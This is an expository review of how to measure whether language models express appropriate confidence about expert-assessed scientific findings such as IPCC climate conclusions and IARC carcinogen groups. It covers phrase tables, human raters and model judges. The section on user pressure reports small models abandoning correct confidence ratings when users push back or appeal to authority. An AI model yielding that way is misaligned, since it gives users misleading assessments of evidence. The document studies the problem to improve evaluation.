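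The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,053 substances and exposures that IARC, the cancer research agency, has sorted into its groups. Accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with it, and was 62.2% at the largest reasoning budget. With this many items, the drop is about two standard errors even if we treat the two runs as separate samples, so it is better supported than any of the accuracy changes on the climate statements. The model still did better than it would have by always answering "Group 3", which would score about 47% because IARC now lists 498 of its 1,060 agents in that group.

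The model's overconfidence on the IARC data rose from 15.6% to 35.6%, but this increase is hard to interpret because calculating an average requires placing every group on one numerical scale, and Group 3 has no place on such a scale. Lacombe and colleagues give a numerical scale only for the IPCC's levels.

All these results come from one superseded model. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models that reason at length were much better calibrated than others on lifespan questions. Both results could be right, because that study compared different models, while this one varied a single model's reasoning budget. Together they give little reason to expect a current model to become more overconfident if it reasoned for longer.

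IARC's classifications date back to 1971, so a model may have memorized many of them. New classifications would avoid this problem, but IARC makes few of them. At three meetings between November 2025 and June 2026, it evaluated nine substances, including the weedkiller atrazine and three phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastics. At about nine a year, it would take more than a decade to collect a hundred.

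### Judging evidence in the prompt

Lu's experiment is closer to what assessment authors do, because the model can read the evidence. Lu collected 612 conclusions from the Sixth Assessment Report, each with its supporting passage. The passages average 1,654 tokens and the conclusions 62. Too few conclusions had "very high" or "very low" confidence, so the models chose between low, medium and high. In a second version, they saw only the conclusion and the name of the report section it came from.

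| Model | Accuracy with the evidence | Accuracy with only the section's name | Macro-F1 with only the section's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% | 41% |
| Always "high" | 55% | 55% | 24% |

Without the evidence, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were only 2 and 3 points more accurate than this baseline, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points, although Lu describes them as substantially more accurate. Their macro-F1 scores were far higher than the baseline's, however, so they did tell the levels apart to some extent, which accuracy alone would not show. The same was true of GPT-4o, even though its accuracy was below the baseline's.

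Adding the evidence raised accuracy by 9 points for DeepSeek-R1, 7 for o3-mini and 17 for GPT-4o. Lu interprets this as evidence that the models evaluate what they read and don't merely remember the report. That is plausible, but memory could produce the same gain. Each passage comes directly before its conclusion in the report, so a model trained on the report may recall the conclusion's label more easily when the prompt includes the passage. Lu acknowledges that the test can't rule out memorisation. Lu also describes hiding the labels in the conclusions but not in the passages, which may contain their own confidence levels.

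No published masked-label test includes a frontier model released in 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compared GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano and two Gemini 2.5 models with a panel of experts on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts answered questions about each paper, including how strong its evidence was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers added a model's answers to the experts' and checked whether agreement fell. It did not fall detectably with either GPT-5 model. The Gemini models were too lenient, and often judged that a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer was met when the experts did not.

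This is encouraging, but 24 papers are too few to reveal small differences, and the experts set a fairly low standard. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of multiple-choice questions, but if a question has four options, at least two of three people answering at random will agree 62.5% of the time. The models also rated one paper at a time, whereas a confidence level sums up a whole body of research. Igoe and colleagues tested 2026 frontier models on sets of related experiments, but they graded the models against measured results, not expert labels.

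### Pressure from the user

A rating is of little use if the model changes it at the first objection. Koneru and colleagues tested for this in a March 2026 study of 770 claims from US National Climate Assessments. They used 19 small and mid-sized open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models have replaced most of them.

Each model rated all four versions of every claim, from the bare claim to the one that included the experts' explanation. It rated each version without pressure and under three kinds of pressure. The user either claimed to know the field and called the evidence weak, asked whether the model was overestimating, or appealed to authority by saying that several researchers considered the evidence limited. The user always pushed for a level far from the experts' choice, asking for "low" if the experts chose "high" or "very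 high" and for "very high" otherwise.

Experts gave 415 of the 770 claims high confidence, so always answering "high" would score 53.9%. Given only the claims and no pressure, Mistral-7B scored 52.9% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.5%. Neither score is evidence that the model can tell strong claims from weak ones. For the RPS, a forecast that ignores the claims and sets each level's probability to its share of the labels averages 0.37, and one that puts all the probability on "high" averages 0.48. A model needs an RPS below 0.37 to show that it has learned anything from the individual claims.

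The appeal to authority cut accuracy on the claims alone to 4.3% for Mistral-7B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and zero for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's probabilities were sharply concentrated in every condition, with an average spread no greater than that of a 90:10 split between neighbouring levels. Under the appeal to authority, it therefore put nearly all its probability on wrong answers, and a grader who looked only at its confidence would have missed the errors. The appeal to authority lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 31.8% to 28.3%, but the user's sceptical question lowered it to 14.7%.

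The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, had the most stable score, 54.2% both with and without the appeal to authority, probably because it gave nearly the same answer to everything, including the user's objection. Always answering "high" would have got only two fewer claims right.

More evidence made some models firmer and others easier to sway. The table shows accuracy under the appeal to authority.

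| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps added | With experts' explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Adding the research gaps lowered the scores of Gemma-3-12B and Llama 3.1 8B by about 5 points each. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a list of unknowns, without the experts' judgement of how much they matter, makes it easier for the model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. For example, a user may say that the evidence for a high-confidence claim is limited, and the prompt now contains several paragraphs about its limits. The experts knew of those gaps and still had high confidence, but the prompt doesn't include this until their explanation is added.

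This account fits the design of the test, because the user pushed for "low" on 76% of the claims, and a list of research gaps also suggests low confidence. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-12B lost twice as much accuracy when the researchers added the description of the evidence, before they added any gaps. Looking separately at the medium-confidence claims, where the user pushed for "very high", would help check the account. If it is right, the research gaps should help models resist the user on those claims.

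Even with the experts' explanation in the prompt, Gemma-3-12B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse under pressure than they would have by always answering "high". The test may partly measure obedience, because each kind of pressure ended with an instruction to rate the claim accordingly, and a model could comply without changing its assessment. Either way, a user who wants to know how strong the evidence is gets a bad answer. Asking separately for the experts' rating and the model's own would help to show whether the model had changed its assessment.

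### Choosing a label and answering a question

In all these climate tests, the model receives a finished claim and picks a confidence level from a list. But if a user asks a chatbot when the Earth was last 2.5°C warmer, the model has to decide which claims to make, whether to mention any uncertainty and how to word it. A model might correctly choose "medium" for the date of 3 million years ago in ClimateX but give a user the same date as plain fact, or it might choose the wrong label but hedge the date sensibly in conversation.

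The ClimateX prompt also asks what climate scientists think. A model can answer correctly without sharing their view, so its score doesn't measure its own confidence in the claims. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that they used models as classifiers and did not test the confidence expressed in longer, free-form answers.

Lu also had the three models write their own conclusions from the IPCC's evidence, including a confidence level. GPT-4o then judged how appropriate the confidence was, and its average scores ranged from 4.87 to 4.98, apparently out of 5. Yet when the same models had to choose a label, they matched the experts at most two-thirds of the time. The more likely explanation seems to be that GPT-4o was a lenient judge, and it was also one of the three models being judged. It is also possible that writing a suitably cautious conclusion is much easier than naming the experts' level.

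## Measuring the confidence in a free-text answer

A grader has to judge from the wording how confident a free-text answer sounds. Grading takes four steps. The grader asks the model a question that a user might ask, finds the sentence that makes the claim the experts assessed, estimates how confident that sentence sounds to a reader, and compares the estimate with the expert label. Most research concerns the third step, but mistakes in the others can also make the grade wrong.

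### Asking the question

The question shouldn't mention confidence. A question such as "Are heatwaves getting worse?" tests whether the model expresses any doubt without being asked to. "How sure are scientists that heatwaves have become more common?" prompts it to recall a label, as the masked-label tests do.

Instructions about length can also affect the result. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) asked seven models 300 climate questions and requested answers of three or four sentences. They acknowledge that conveying uncertainty well in so little space may be hard. A grader interested in everyday use should leave the length open and ask each question several times, because a model may hedge in one response and not in the next.

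A model answering an open question may never make the assessed claim. A grader should report how often this happens. Otherwise a model could score well by discussing only the findings that are easy to word correctly.

### Finding the claim

Bulian and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out one to three key statements from each answer and used these statements to look up evidence. A grader could use the same method to find the statement closest to the assessed claim, then check that the two match in content.

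Models tend to broaden scientific findings when they restate them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number of generalised summaries rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models broadened conclusions least.

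For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by experts for a medical journal's digest. Because this ratio compares odds, the models generalised less than 4.85 times as often as the experts. If 30% of the expert summaries had generalised conclusions, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have them.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from 2025 or earlier and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. IPCC findings are often present-tense generalisations themselves, because they combine many studies. The grader should therefore compare an answer with the assessed finding and not penalise the present tense in itself.

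These changes matter for measuring confidence because they can alter the strength of a claim without adding or removing a hedge. "The treatment reduced deaths among participants" and "the treatment reduces deaths" are both unhedged, but the second claims much more. A program that only counts hedges would give them the same score.

A model used as a judge might also miss the difference. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions and generics (unquantified statements like "parental warmth is protective") higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. The paper did not repeat the summary test.

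### Hedged in one place, asserted in another

An answer may begin "Yes, heatwaves are getting worse" and end "scientists are still studying these trends". A grader who scores only the opening sentence misses the caveat, but scoring the whole answer may mean applying the caveat to claims it doesn't qualify. A reasonable compromise is to show readers the whole answer and then ask them to rate one claim in it.

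An automatic method needs a rule for combining hedges. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) average them in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, citing earlier research in which listeners did roughly the same when one statement contained several probability terms. That research doesn't show how readers interpret a caveat that comes three sentences later.

Averaging can also go wrong within a sentence, as in "I am sure that sea level is likely to rise by more than half a metre". According to the phrase table that Duan and colleagues compiled, people read "sure" as 83% and "likely" as about 66%, so the average is 74%. But the speaker is sure that the rise is likely, so the probability is still about 66%. "Sure" describes how firm the grounds for that probability are, much as an IPCC confidence level does.

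### Phrase tables

That table covers 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. It gives 92% for "almost certain" and 85% for "very likely". Scoring with a table like this takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone check how a score was calculated.

Its weakness is that it ignores everything except the listed phrases. "I think" has a value of 63% and "think" has 49%, so the score can depend on whether a program matches the whole phrase or only the verb. A table also can't adjust for the event described, although people interpret the same word differently for different events. The averaging formula divides by the number of phrases found, so it gives no score to an answer that contains none.

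Duan and colleagues made a second table by choosing the values that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. In this table, "almost certain" has a value of 68%, "very likely" has 36% and "likely" has zero. A low value means that GPT-4o tended to be wrong when it used the phrase. It doesn't show how GPT-4o interprets the phrase. The second table could help someone decide whether to trust GPT-4o, but the human table is the right one for measuring perceived confidence.

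### Human raters

People can judge tone, word order and context together, but they read a hedge as a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Terranova and colleagues collected ratings of 560 answers in seven languages, each worded to express a certain level of confidence. Raters gave the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to assign to its answer. The average gap between the two was 23 percentage points in English, and across the seven languages it ranged from 22 in Italian to 29 in Hindi.

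Readings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures to the least certain expressions, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures to the most certain ones. A grader therefore can't rely on a translated English phrase table.

Each expression had seven to ten usable raters. The researchers excluded people who gave a minimum below 40% for a high-certainty phrase or a maximum above 60% for a low-certainty one. This removes careless raters but may also remove some who understood the phrase differently, so the true disagreement could be larger than measured. If readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten readers is accurate to within about 9 points, at two standard errors. Getting within 5 points takes 36 readers.

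Bulian and colleagues had three raters with relevant education assess each climate answer. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the answer "appropriately conveys the uncertainty involved". The seven models' average scores ranged from 2.05 for ChatGPT to 2.55 for Falcon-180B, well below their accuracy scores of 2.81 to 3.81. Depending on the model, raters ticked "uncertainty missing" in 57 to 88% of cases and "consensus missing" in 9 to 22%. This suggests that the answers overclaimed more often than they underclaimed.

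But the scores depended heavily on the procedure. In the main study, raters saw GPT-4's critique of each answer, with quotations from Wikipedia. The table shows how other raters scored GPT-4's answers without the critiques.

| Raters of GPT-4's answers | Average uncertainty score |
|---|---|
| Saw a critique | 2.21 |
| Saw none, but had seen critiques in earlier studies | 2.78 |
| Had never seen critiques | 3.38 |

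The gap between the first and last rows is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. The critiques helped raters find real faults. In a separate check with 30 deliberately flawed answers, a majority of raters found 77% of the flaws with critiques and 60% without. But every answer in that check had a flaw, so it doesn't measure how often critiques lead raters to see faults that aren't there.

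Raters also disagreed about individual answers. For one model, two raters agreed only 49% of the time on whether uncertainty was missing. Bulian and colleagues conclude that three raters are enough to compare models but not to grade single answers.

The task was difficult partly because raters had to judge both how certain the answer sounded and how certain the science was, without an expert label to consult. It would help if raters judged only how certain the answer sounded and the grader then compared their ratings with the assessment.

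### Language models as judges

A model judge can read thousands of whole answers at little cost. It may also match the average reader's judgment better than a randomly chosen person does. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. They then gave similar prompts to ten models.

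Other researchers have found larger gaps. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how models and 123 people read 17 phrases. GPT-3.5's readings differed significantly from people's on 11 of the phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases and compared them with pooled results from 20 studies of people.

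| Study | Reader | Phrases | Gap from people's typical reading, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | One person, on average | 14 phrases | 8.9 |
| | GPT-4 | 14 phrases | 4.6 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 14 phrases | 12.0 |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4 | "likely" | 15 |
| | GPT-4 | "probable", "unlikely" | 10 |
| | GPT-4 | "almost certain", "highly likely" | 0 |
| *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* | Average of 19 models | "possible" | 14 |

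An error of 15 points can change a grade. If readers take an answer to mean 78%, the middle of "likely" on the exclusive reading, a judge that is 15 points too high puts it at 93%, in the range for "very likely". The August 2026 study found that models generally gave higher figures than people, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". A judge that gives higher figures than people would report too much overclaiming and too little underclaiming.

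In the same study, the models put the phrases in the same order as people did, so their ranking of answers is more trustworthy than their percentages. A grader who needs percentages can have people rate a sample of the answers, use those ratings to fit a correction to the judge's scores, and apply it to the rest. The correction should be specific to the judge and the language. When Tang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 in English and in Chinese, its median readings of "we doubt" were 40 points apart.

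Some small models are too inconsistent for any correction to help much. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* had each model choose a phrase for a given probability, then separately asked it what probability the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original probability by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were off by 27 to 28 points, which is worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50%.

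Asking a judge model to explain its scores doesn't guarantee better scores. Explanations usually made each model's own answers more consistent, but they increased the differences between models. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b estimated the probability of the prompt's text occurring instead of doing the task.

Terranova and colleagues compared three automatic methods on their human-rated answers. The best method found the most similar rated expressions and averaged their values, with an average error of 7.5 points. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task was off by 18.3 points. An extended phrase table can therefore be more accurate than a small model, but this result provides little evidence about how well a frontier model would judge confidence.

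### A judge that has its own view of the claim

A more serious problem is that a model's own belief about a claim affects how confident it thinks a speaker is. Belem and colleagues attached the same phrases to true and false statements from easy trivia questions. The speaker's confidence should be rated the same in both cases, but the six models that best matched human readings rated it 7 points higher on average when the statement was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

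The researchers also asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies. In both, scientists believed a conclusion was "probable". For the study concluding that humans are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For the study concluding that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link".

In a test based on expert labels, this bias tends to hide the errors the test is meant to detect. Suppose the experts are virtually certain of a finding and an answer calls it "possible". A judge that believes the finding will read "possible" as more confident than people do, and so understate the underclaiming. If the experts have low confidence in a finding and the answer calls it "probable", a judge that also doubts the finding will read the word as weaker than people do and understate the overclaiming.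 The more closely the judge's beliefs match the experts' assessment, the more it will understate these errors. The bias can also make a correctly worded answer about a well-established finding look overconfident.

Telling the judge to ignore its own opinion may not be enough. Belem and colleagues asked explicitly for the speaker's view, and the bias still appeared. Newer models may be less biased. A grader can check by giving the judge the same wording with true and false claims, and comparing the difference in its ratings with the difference in human readers' ratings. A grader can also replace the claim with a neutral one, as in "it is likely that the finding holds". This stops the judge's opinion about the climate from affecting the rating, but it also removes any legitimate effect that the subject has on readers.

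### Claims with no marker

None of these methods establishes how confident a plain statement sounds. Terranova and colleagues had people rate only answers that contain an expression of confidence, so the ratings aren't direct evidence about sentences without one. Earlier studies found that English speakers rely heavily on plain answers, which supports giving those answers a high confidence score. But readers' reliance on an answer doesn't show whether they think it is 85% or 99% likely to be true.

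*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, published in May 2026, uses a prompt that tells judges to score an unhedged sentence towards 100. If a test adopts this rule and finds that models overclaim, part of that finding comes from the rule. The prompt also asks for a score near 100 when an answer firmly states that there is too little information, so "there isn't enough evidence to say whether tropical cyclones have become more frequent" would count as highly confident, although it conveys the experts' low confidence well.

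The best remedy is to include unhedged statements among the sentences that people rate. A grader can then use the average rating of those statements in place of 100.

### Confidence as a spread of readings

The same work represents each answer's perceived confidence as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 100% whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the average reading. The sum a + b is the concentration, which is higher when readers agree more closely. An answer with a = 8 and b = 2 has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of about 12 points. An answer with a = 80 and b = 20 has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 4 points. A phrase table with one number per phrase could not distinguish these two answers.

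The method then uses these curves to rewrite answers:

1. Three small language models each score an answer three times, and the researchers fit a curve to the nine scores.
2. A correction learned from questions with known answers moves the mean towards the model's actual accuracy.
3. A program finds the five hedges whose own curves are closest to the corrected one.
4. Another model rewrites the answer, guided by those hedges.

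Rewriting cut calibration error by up to 58% in tests on three sets of questions. The three judges that measured the rewritten answers had also supplied the curves for the hedges, so the result shows that the new wording had the intended effect on those judges, but people may read it differently.

The evidence that the judges rate confidence as people do is a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. That figure may overstate the agreement, because the judges' prompt included human ratings of confidence phrases from the same source as the test. The correlation would also be just as high if a judge always rated 15 points too high. Two of the three judges were versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, and small models from those families did worst on the consistency test in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*

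Terranova and colleagues used curves based on human ratings to compare the confidence people perceive in a model's answers with the model's internal signals. Token probabilities were better calibrated than hedges on multiple-choice questions, but hedges were better calibrated when the models wrote free answers. On free answers, the calibration error was 0.49 for hedges as people would read them and 0.54 for average token probabilities. Both errors are very large, so neither signal is a good guide to whether these models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, answer correctly.

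### One answer, step by step

The answer and readings in this example are invented, except for the phrase table's value for "likely". A user asks, "Are heatwaves getting worse because of climate change?" The model replies, "Yes. Heatwaves have likely become more frequent over most land since the 1950s. Human-caused climate change is the main reason."

The reply contains two claims that the IPCC assessed. The IPCC judged the trend virtually certain, meaning a probability of at least 99%, and has high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main driver. The reply's wording matches the scope of these findings, so the grader can move on to assessing how much confidence it conveys.

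For the trend, the phrase table gives 65.5% for "likely" and ignores the "Yes". Five of ten readers take the answer to mean 70%, and the other five take it to mean 90% because they give more weight to the "Yes". A model judge that already treats the claim as true assigns 90%. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and 99%. When there are several readers, their squared differences are averaged.

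| Method | Reading of the trend claim | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase table | 65.5% | 0.112 |
| Ten readers | 70% or 90%, average 80% | 0.046 |
| Model judge | 90% | 0.008 |

The answer underclaims by all three methods, but the phrase table's penalty is about fourteen times the judge's. A grader would learn almost nothing by comparing one model's score from a phrase table with another's from a model judge.

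The claim about the cause has no marker, so the phrase table can't score it. The expert label is a confidence level, so the grader asks the ten readers how strong the evidence sounds, from low to very high. Three choose "high" and seven choose "very high". Using these shares as weights gives an RPS of 0.49, since (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the grader had assumed that a plain statement means "very high", the RPS would have been 1. The more lenient rule, which accepts plain statements of high-confidence findings, would give no penalty.

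The reply underclaims on the trend and slightly overclaims on the cause, so a single score for the whole reply could hide both errors. The grader can also ask the readers which of the two claims sounds firmer, without asking for percentages. If most of them choose the claim about the cause, the reply has reversed the experts' order of confidence.
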